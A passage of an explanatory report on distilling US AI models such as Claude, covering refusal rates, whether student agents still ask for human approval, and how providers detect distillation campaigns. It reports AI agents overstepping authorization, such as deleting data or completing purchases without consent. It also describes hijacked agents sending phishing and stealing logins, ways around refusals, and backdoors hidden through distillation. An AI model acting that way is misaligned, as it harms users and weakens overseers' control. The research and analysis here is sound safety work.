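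R1's other training may also have lowered its score. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers in about 15% of cases, fewer than R1, which DeepSeek built from it. The reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason could have caused the difference, as it seems to have done in the models that Kini and colleagues tested. But the evidence on R1 is mixed. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions and V3 refused 59.8%.

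A third explanation for weak refusals is the developer's priorities. Training on about 15,000 suitable examples tripled the refusal rate of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. A large company that releases a model with weak refusals could have afforded such training, so the weakness reflects its decisions about safety at least as much as the source of its coding examples.

As with capability, researchers could isolate the effect of distillation only by training the same model with and without the teacher's answers. CAISI compares finished models that differ in their base models, training data and filters. Buyers and officials can use its results to see how a Chinese model responds to harmful requests, but not to separate what the model lost through distillation from what its developer never taught it.

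## Does the student still ask for human authorization?

A student that refuses every harmful request could still wipe a customer database without asking for human authorization. Whether it should ask depends on who gave the order, what that person has already approved and whether anyone could undo the deletion.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to the trash fits the request, but the agent may need to ask before deleting it permanently. In another pair, the agent considers the same calendar change after the user has asked it either to move a meeting or only to check for conflicts. A refusal test would miss both cases because neither involves a harmful request.

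An agent can also complete its task and exceed its authority in the same session. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overstepping. Each task has an instruction, a completion test and a list of acts the user did not authorize. Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task.

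### Where the rule to ask comes from

An agent may stop for approval because of its training, its instructions, the software around it or a contract.

| Source of the rule | Example | Does it appear in the teacher's outputs? | Who decides for the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | The model asks before a permanent deletion | Yes, if the task reaches such a point | The developer, through its choice of training data |
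| Developer's instructions | Hidden text tells the model to ask before deleting | Only through their effect on the model's behavior | Whoever runs the student |
| Permission software | A program holds the deletion until an administrator approves it | No | Whoever runs the student |
| Provider's contract | The terms forbid a use, and the provider can close the account | No | Nobody, because the student's operator needs no account |

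Instructions can change what the teacher model writes, but a developer distilling Claude writes those instructions and can leave out any rule about human approval.

Instructions strongly affect whether models stay within what the user has authorized. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Pochampally found that three US models almost perfectly followed explicit written rules about when to ask. If a student follows instructions well, whoever runs it could therefore restore much of this behavior with a few lines of text.

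The agent software can matter even more. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the software. In *SNARE* (2026), Qu, Liu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation across 10,000 runs to the software, 21% to the model and 23% to the particular combination of the two. OpenHands, a program that tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates in the first study, but it had the highest rate in the second, 57.2%, when paired with Zhipu's GLM-5.

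Zhang and colleagues found much less difference between programs, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. They deliberately left the unauthorized acts possible, so the software could do less to protect the user. A student's behavior in use will therefore depend heavily on choices its operator makes after distillation.

### Three records of the same deletion

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out inactive customer accounts. The agent finds 4,200 accounts that nobody has used for two years. It has one tool to archive accounts and another to delete them permanently. The agent's trace (the record of its messages, commands and results) could take several forms.

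In the first trace, the agent reports that deletion would be permanent and that 12 of the accounts have unpaid refunds, then asks whether to proceed. The manager tells it to keep those 12, and it deletes the other 4,188. A student trained on this trace gets an example of asking before an irreversible act and then following the answer. It would also need examples in which the manager says no, someone without authority says yes, or the agent only archives the accounts and has no reason to ask.

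Without that variety, the student might simply learn to ask whenever it sees the word "delete". Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule to demonstrate this weakness. The rule agreed with human judges on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of ten AI models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature.

The second trace comes from a session with approvals switched off. The agent finds the accounts, deletes all 4,200 and reports success. The student learns to go straight from search to deletion. A developer that collects millions of traces has a practical reason to switch approvals off, since it has nobody available to answer the agent's questions.

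A trace can look much the same even with approvals on, if the software requests the approval instead of the model. The model issues the deletion command, the software holds it, a manager clicks "approve", and the model receives the result. Because the model never asked for approval, the student learns to issue the command without asking, even though its own software may not have an approval step.

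The third trace has passed a filter for completed tasks. Let $a$ be the share of the teacher's sessions in which it asks, and let $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{act}}$ be the completion rates with and without a question. The share of questions left in the training data is

$$a' = \frac{a\,c_{\text{ask}}}{a\,c_{\text{ask}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{act}}}.$$

Suppose the teacher asks for authorization in 60% of sessions and completes the task 90% of the time when it goes ahead. If nobody answers its requests, $c_{\text{ask}}$ is 0 and the filter removes every example of asking. If a simulated manager approves half the requests, $c_{\text{ask}}$ is 0.45 and the teacher asks in 43% of the sessions that remain. If the manager approves them all, the share stays at 60%. The student learns to complete tasks in every case, but how often it asks depends on whether the developer arranged for someone to reply.

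Developers do filter out unfinished sessions. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes students trained on 8,100 successful traces from each of several teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6. But a 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 15.4% after training on the successful Claude traces. A developer could probably keep sessions that stopped at a question without the student losing much ability.

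How often the teacher asks also limits what a student can learn. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked less often when they carried out tasks than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, so Claude's outputs would probably give a student many more examples of asking. Across all models, overstepping occurred in 14.0% of runs with a consultation and 21.6% of runs without one.

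Later training can remove or build the habit of asking for authorization. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a shopping agent trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final state of a database. When researchers hid the customer's "yes", the agent went ahead anyway 18% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. A student that had copied this habit from its teacher could lose it in the same way.

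A Chinese developer can teach its model to ask for authorization without copying the habit from Claude. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes using annotated examples to teach a phone agent when to hand control back to the user before a payment or deletion. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that rewarding an agent for good questions on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, though the agent was requesting missing information rather than permission.

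### Do an agent's habits pass through distillation?

No published study appears to have distilled a teacher that asks for approval and measured how often the student asks. The closest test is *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), in which Dang, Xie and Younis trained a small Llama model to prefer deleting things to archiving or suspending them. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that called for no deletion. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

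The experiment tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose deletion or a milder action. For comparison, the experiment also included students trained by two other teachers. One teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and the other had learned the same tasks as the deletion teacher but with reversible actions.

| Student's teacher | Chose a destructive action first, in a written plan (%) | Destroyed something, in a simulation that carried out its commands (%) |
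|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Trained to delete | 35.5 | 33.9 |

Part of the effect on written plans came from the short format, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. This part mostly disappeared when students could investigate first, but the deletion teacher's students still destroyed far more than the others.

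Results varied widely among three students trained in the same way, which chose destruction in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. When the student was a Qwen model instead of Llama, the average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three Qwen students became less destructive. The Qwen test is closer to the situation of a Chinese company distilling Claude, so the evidence that such a company's model would pick up hidden habits is weak.

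Students also inherited caution. A student of the teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them on 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. The filter had left reversible actions in the plans, so the student may simply have imitated them. But when Dang and colleagues taught a teacher to delete only after a particular phrase, its students did not inherit that condition. Asking for authorization is also conditional, since an agent should ask in some circumstances and act in others. However, the teacher had learned its condition only weakly, so this result does not rule out students inheriting conditional habits.

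Agent training can also make a model behave worse even without a badly behaved teacher. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a Llama model that leaked information in 4.6% of trials of a test scenario. After training on artificial records of tool use, it leaked information in about 24% of trials, whether or not researchers had filtered harmful actions out of the records. Training on records that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly found that training on harmless web tasks made models more likely to complete harmful ones. As with refusals, some of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

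Comparing finished products adds little evidence. When tasks put ordinary, non-malicious pressure on the agent, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 overstepped in 28.7% of Zhang and colleagues' runs, compared with 25.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling Claude and GPT, but GLM's rate is closer to Claude's than Claude's is to GPT's.

### Whose instructions does the agent follow?

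An agent also needs to follow instructions only from those entitled to give them. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a website. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

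An agent that checked with its user before sending an unexpected email would defeat many of these attacks, so the results are consistent with the models failing to ask for authorization when they should. But an agent can also resist an attack by recognizing it, without asking the user. The test therefore does not measure how often DeepSeek's models seek approval. It also cannot show whether distillation made them vulnerable.

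Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on it, and none succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model did succeed, and it needed fewer attempts than it did against closed US models, which again had their providers' filters on. If Zhipu distilled US models, as it is accused of doing, then a company can do so and still build an agent that resists publicly known attacks.

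### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with two versions of one teacher, equally capable but differing in how readily they ask for approval. Both would do the same tasks under the three conditions in the deletion example: with a person answering, with approvals switched off, and with a filter that keeps only completed tasks. Researchers would train students on each set of traces, using a different base model from the teacher's, and train another group on similar traces that no teacher model wrote. They would test the students before and after reinforcement learning.

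The tests should vary who gives the order, what that person has approved and whether the act is reversible. They should also count unnecessary questions, because a student that asked about everything would otherwise score perfectly. Each condition would need many students. The standard deviation across Dang and colleagues' three main students was 25.6 percentage points, which makes the standard error of their average $25.6/\sqrt{3} \approx 15$ points. If the rate of asking varies as much across students, reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 26 students per condition.

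### Approval for the use of force

Suppose an army uses Claude to direct armed drones, and its rules require an officer to approve each strike. In a well-designed command system, the model can only propose a target, and the weapon stays locked until the officer enters a code. This lock is part of the command system, not the model, so it would stay in place if the army replaced Claude with a student model, and another army would not get it by copying Claude.

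The model's trained habits matter if the army lets the model send commands directly to the weapon. A model that tends to ask might wait for an officer's approval, while a student trained only on uninterrupted sessions might act without it. But an army that wants human approval has no good reason to rely on this tendency, given how often even the best models overstep on office tasks.

A provider can also set limits by contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic sought assurances the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the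 government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic can negotiate limits such as a ban on autonomous weapons only with a customer that needs its permission or its servers. A foreign military running a student model distilled from Claude on its own machines would need neither, so those limits in Anthropic's terms would not bind it.

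## Would a state's developers have an unrestricted model without distillation?

Anthropic can't restrict how an army uses a model that runs on the army's own machines, whether or not the model learned anything from Claude. Whoever holds a model's weights decides what it refuses, which filters are applied to it, and whether it must wait for an officer's approval. The holder can train a model without refusals from the start, or remove refusals from a finished model for far less than it cost to build. On this view, a state's developers would use distillation to make a model more capable, but they wouldn't need it to make the model unrestricted.

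### Routes to an unrestricted model

An army can get help from a language model in several ways, and a US company can block its requests in only one of them.

| What the army uses | Who outside China can block a request | Where the ability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, through a disguised account | Anthropic, if it notices | Anthropic's training |
| A downloaded US model, such as Meta's Llama | Nobody | Meta's training |
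| A Chinese model that learned from no US teacher | Nobody | The Chinese developer's training |
| A Chinese model distilled from Claude | Nobody | The Chinese developer's training and Claude's answers |

Chinese researchers have used downloaded US models for years. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters story from November 2024, describes one paper that used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare and another that used Llama to process data for police decisions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta could not switch off a model on someone else's computer. Developers of Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, cannot switch off downloaded copies either.

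A state's developers don't need distillation to get a model without refusals, because they could leave refusals out of a model trained entirely on their own data. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, an April 2026 White House memo says distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". This wording suggests that safeguards are copied along with capabilities and are then removed, but most of Claude's safeguards never reach the student model. The memo is right that some of the loss may be intentional, since a developer may delete any refusals that carry over.

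A model that refuses nothing is of little use to an army if it can't do much. It is therefore more plausible to claim only that distillation, if it makes a model more capable, gives a dangerous tool sooner to an owner who was already free to use the model for anything. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much sooner.

A shortage of computing could also delay a state's developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Its models would be less capable as a result, but Moonshot would still decide which requests they refuse.

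### Can a developer gain a blocked ability by itself?

Hacking is a useful test of the narrower claim, because US providers block requests for advanced hacking help and Chinese developers publish their models' hacking scores. If Chinese models could learn hacking only from US models, the providers' filters would be a serious obstacle.

Kimi K3 gives some support to that idea. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the joint US-British evaluation of July 2026, K3 failed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks in a test called ExploitBench. The most capable US models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. Those answers would include few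 examples of advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. If this is right, the filters limited K3's abilities even though K3 did not inherit them. But Moonshot, which denies that it built K3 through distillation, may have given it little hacking practice.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, shows what such practice can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Zhipu's own tests gave these scores:

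| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws), % | ExploitBench (exploiting flaws), % |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, built on the same base model, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. Zhipu had not aimed for such a large gain in exploiting flaws, but the model learned to exploit them because doing so earned rewards during training.

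Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, and Claude's ordinary coding answers may have helped GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.3 is not a clear example of progress without distillation. But a model that can already program can improve at hacking by practicing attacks on software, without a teacher model that answers hacking questions.

Moonshot's next model provides similar evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot achieved this three months after K3 came out, despite removing cyberattack material from the training data. Unless Moonshot distilled from a US model that would answer hacking questions, the gain probably came from its own training.

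### Restrictions follow the owner's wishes

Chinese developers also add their own restrictions, most visibly on politics. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 under which AI systems must "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". Public-facing products must pass a security assessment before launch, and technical standards turn the political requirements into tests. Remler finds that each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). CAISI now measures this with a "CCP alignment score".

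Anthropic says DeepSeek probably used Claude's answers to steer its own models away from censored subjects. If so, the campaign that allegedly helped DeepSeek get around Anthropic's restrictions also helped it apply the Chinese government's. According to the White House memo, distillation lets foreign actors undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That description fits a model with different restrictions as well as a model with none.

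Moonshot restricted K3.1 Pro for a reason closer to those US providers give. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, amid growing fears of AI-driven cyberattacks. According to Constantin, removing the cyberattack material lowered the hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. This kind of safeguard can still work after someone downloads the weights and gets around the model's refusals, because the model lacks the removed knowledge. But the reduction was modest, and the model still hacks far better than its predecessor. The 90.5% figure also implies that Moonshot tested a version with the material left in, which it could keep for its own use or give to the state.

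Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing and let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. These restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continue to require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Weaker restrictions can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after guardrails on US models blocked its requests.

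Even an army may want limits on its models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a 2025 study by Cheung and Lau for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese defense institutes that favor DeepSeek also call for oversight that preserves human authority. Military experts complained that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. An army that has the model's weights can try to train this behavior out. Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but that is not evidence of how their systems work.

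These cases count against calling every distilled model unrestricted. K3.1 Pro as released also refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests for help with attacks, though its safeguards are easy to get around. But no outside party can enforce those refusals, and in China the developer may not have the final decision either. According to Remler, the rules there give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Officials who wanted a version with fewer restrictions could take a private model's weights, or download an open model's, and alter them.

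### Which developers are linked to the state?

By one definition, all Chinese developers are state-linked. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", and another law requires cooperation with the security services. The national strategy of military-civil fusion aims to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Remler concludes that practical friction slows this down, but that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Party. These duties apply equally to DeepSeek and to a company that has never dealt with the army, so they are evidence only of what the state could demand, not of what it has received.

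Ownership, funding and reported use differ more.

| Company | Known backers | Reported military or police use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Began with money from High-Flyer, a private hedge fund | Dozens of army procurement notices, a military vehicle and police pilot projects |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Shareholders on the New York and Hong Kong exchanges | One army tender in a 2025 review; very likely in military intelligence tools |
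| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Investors have included city governments' funds | Very likely in military intelligence tools |
| MiniMax | Investors have included Alibaba and Tencent | Indirect ties |
| Moonshot | Investors have included Alibaba | Indirect ties |

The table's last column is partly based on SCSP's distinction between documented state use and research, as with DeepSeek and Qwen, and indirect ties, as with MiniMax and Moonshot. The judgment about intelligence tools comes from *Artificial Eyes*, in which Recorded Future says the Chinese military has very likely also used models from Meta and OpenAI for this purpose.

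State funding is a poor predictor of military use. DeepSeek started with private funding, yet it appears in Chinese military documents far more often than its rivals. In a November 20 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state policy and capital back China's open-weight releases in general. The report also has an annex on Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force, but the public version of that annex is less than a page long, and a further annex is classified.

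#### DeepSeek

US officials made their most direct accusation in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. In the Taipei Times (2025) version of the report, the official said this support went beyond access to DeepSeek's open models and included technology services to military research institutions. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and defense industry.

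If the official is right, DeepSeek is a supplier to the security forces, which is a much closer link than a legal duty to assist. But Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official released no evidence for the other claims. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's Defense Ministry called the story a "slander and smear". The ministry did not address the details. A State Department spokesperson repeated the main accusation on the record that October. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek to a US trade blacklist, but the administration held off.

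Journalists and researchers have since found public documents that support part of the accusation. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters story from October 2025 carried by NDTV, reports that a dozen army tenders that year indicated use of DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The army's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 50, DeepSeek appeared in roughly one notice in 90,000, though most of the others presumably had nothing to do with AI.

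These notices show that the army wants DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek supplies them. Private contractors won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. A contractor can download the weights, build a tool and sell it to the army without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Public records have not confirmed the official's claim that DeepSeek does more than make its weights available. The high share of private contractors seems particular to DeepSeek. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 11 of the top 15 winners of AI-related military contracts were state-owned companies or defense research institutions.

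The reported uses range from office work to weapons:

- The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60 in February 2025, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour.
- A procurement document cited in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* requests a DeepSeek-enabled system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.
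- Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).
- Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.
- Police forces are testing DeepSeek for combining case data and advising officers, but mostly use it to draft documents and for other basic tasks.

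Reuters could not establish whether all the military products in its review had been built. Tenders and patents are better evidence of what someone wants than of what an army has. Some military experts doubt that DeepSeek's models suit the battlefield. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an army academy who consider R1 too large for small autonomous machines.

### Has a distilled ability reached the army or police?

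To trace a skill from a US model to a military or police force, a researcher would have to show that the US model's answers trained a particular student model, that the student gained the skill from those answers, and that the force uses the student for that skill in its operations. No public source appears to establish all three.

The nearest case is a 2025 paper in which researchers from the army's Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5 to summarize source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reports that the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The domestic model could run entirely within military networks. According to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline, the researchers wanted this because they considered outside models unsuitable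 for classified information. The unit's role is uncertain. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force because its number begins with 96.

The paper shows that a military student model learned a skill from a US teacher model, but it doesn't show that any unit uses the student model in its work. The skill was summarizing code, which ChatGPT does for anyone. The researchers escaped OpenAI's control over where the model ran and who could see the data, so this case supports the argument about weights better than the claim that distillation strips safeguards.

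Two other cases are further from use, as the studies report on trained models and not on police or military deployments. Researchers at the North University of China, which has roots in the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a text classifier, which they proposed for monitoring and moderating social media. A team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and greatly improved their own model's performance with this data.

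Several of the more alarming examples of distillation did not use a US model as the teacher. Reuters describes military researchers who used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone and support targeting when communications are cut. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group also shrank Chinese security models this way, for street cameras that identify faces. Distillation is a standard way to fit a model onto small hardware, and these accounts give no sign that the abilities came from Claude or GPT. Cheung argues that some Chinese models used for public security were themselves partly distilled from Western ones, citing tests in which Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Such answers can also come from web text in a model's training data.

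Cheung also cites a University of Science and Technology of China paper as an attempt to hide distillation from detection. Its title and method concern backdoors in a model that several parties train together, which is a separate security problem from copying US models. The paper uses distillation to make the backdoors harder to detect.

The military may have done more than the published papers show, since Cheung estimates that work is published one to two years after researchers finish it, and secret projects may never be published. Even so, he concludes that distilling Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI. SCSP draws a route from US models through Chinese student models to state systems, but labels it an illustration, "not a traced chain for every model".

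The route through DeepSeek has the best evidence of military use and the weakest evidence of distillation from US models. Norinco unveiled its vehicle about a month after the original R1 came out, so the vehicle must have used a model that predates at least nine of the twelve US models DeepSeek allegedly distilled. Even if DeepSeek's models had learned from GPT-4 or GPT-4o's answers by then, someone would still have to show that the vehicle uses a skill gained from those answers. CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to isolate distillation's contribution to a large Chinese model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

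## How do providers detect distillation?

A provider can look for distillation while someone is collecting its model's answers, by searching its own records of accounts, payments and prompts. It can also examine a rival's model after release for traces of those answers.

### Signs of collection

A single prompt is rarely suspicious. In February 2026 Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, which told Claude it was an expert data analyst and asked for insights supported by complete reasoning. A business customer might write the same thing. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

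In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI tell US companies to watch for use out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists logins to one account from many network addresses and activity around the clock without the breaks a person would take. *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) says the agencies also describe accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of requests on a single topic.

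Ordinary customers can produce every one of these signs.

| Sign | Why distillation produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use on a cheap subscription | A team shares a flat-rate plan to lower the cost of each answer | Enthusiastic individual users |
| Maximum use from the first day | The collecting software is ready before the account exists | A company switching from another provider |
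| Activity at all hours from many addresses | Several people or programs share the account | A business running automated agents |
| Shared payment details and timing | One buyer controls many accounts | An employer paying for its staff |
| Many versions of one prompt | The developer wants examples of one skill | An app that adds the same instructions to every request |
| Requests for hidden reasoning | Reasoning traces are valuable training data | Curious users and safety researchers |

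Anthropic has built several classifiers to recognize these patterns, including requests that make Claude write out reasoning for use as training data. It also uses "behavioral fingerprinting", which presumably identifies an operation by its behavior when the account names change, and tools that link accounts acting together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns.

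Providers need to link accounts because each one may look ordinary by itself. Anthropic's June complaint about Alibaba described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using an AI agent can easily exceed. The accounts in use on a given day were probably busier, since Anthropic says resellers replace accounts as it bans them, but a limit on daily use would still have missed many of them.

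Researchers have tried to detect such campaigns from the prompts alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a method that compares a whole batch of incoming prompts with a sample of normal traffic. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, then computes a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

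$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{batch, batch}) + \overline{k}(\text{normal, normal}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{batch, normal})$$

Here $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two prompts drawn from the groups in brackets. Suppose two normal prompts have an average similarity of 0.2. A normal batch then scores $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$. If a batch contains thousands of versions of the data-analyst prompt, its prompts might have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another but still 0.2 to normal traffic. That batch would score $0.6 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The method can also find a campaign spread over many accounts, because a batch can include prompts from all of them.

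Providers can sometimes infer a sender's goal from the prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarizes. The prompts included an instruction to write its thinking in the main language of the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. Google did not name the sender and attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, not only in China.

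Detecting a campaign early does not always stop it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but still counted more than 13 million exchanges.

### Why one signal is not enough

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them are distilling. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 distillers and 9,999 other customers, and the share of correct flags is

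$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about 105 innocent customers for each distiller it removed.

Requiring a second signal helps a great deal if innocent customers rarely show both. In the table, each signal alone is assumed to have the same error rates as the first.

| Accounts the provider flags | Distillers | Other customers | Correct flags |
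|---|---|---|---|
| Those with one signal | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Those with two unrelated signals | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Those with three unrelated signals | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| Those with two signals that often occur together | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

In the last row, half of the innocent customers with the first signal also have the second. Heavy use and activity at all hours could easily overlap this much, since a business that runs automated agents would show both. Adding more measures of volume therefore helps little. A provider learns more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as volume, payment details and the subject of the prompts.

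Providers can also assess groups of accounts together. If 200 accounts share a payment card and send versions of the same prompt at the same times, that pattern is much stronger evidence than anything a single account does. But a group may still be innocent. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the example of a customer that benchmarks a model from ten accounts. A monitor with access only to the prompts would misclassify this customer as a distiller, because it detects a coordinated change of topic but not the purpose behind it.

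Anthropic published no error rates with its February announcement, so outsiders can't tell how often its detectors flag innocent customers. Paganini and SecureWorld warn that heavy legitimate use could trigger false alarms. If the provider responds by asking for more information, it does little harm to an innocent customer, but a ban or secretly altered answers could disrupt the customer's business.

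### Why providers need each other's records

According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread requests across providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. When one route closes, their software moves the traffic to another. A provider that bans a group of accounts may therefore only push the campaign to a competitor, which has to detect it from the beginning.

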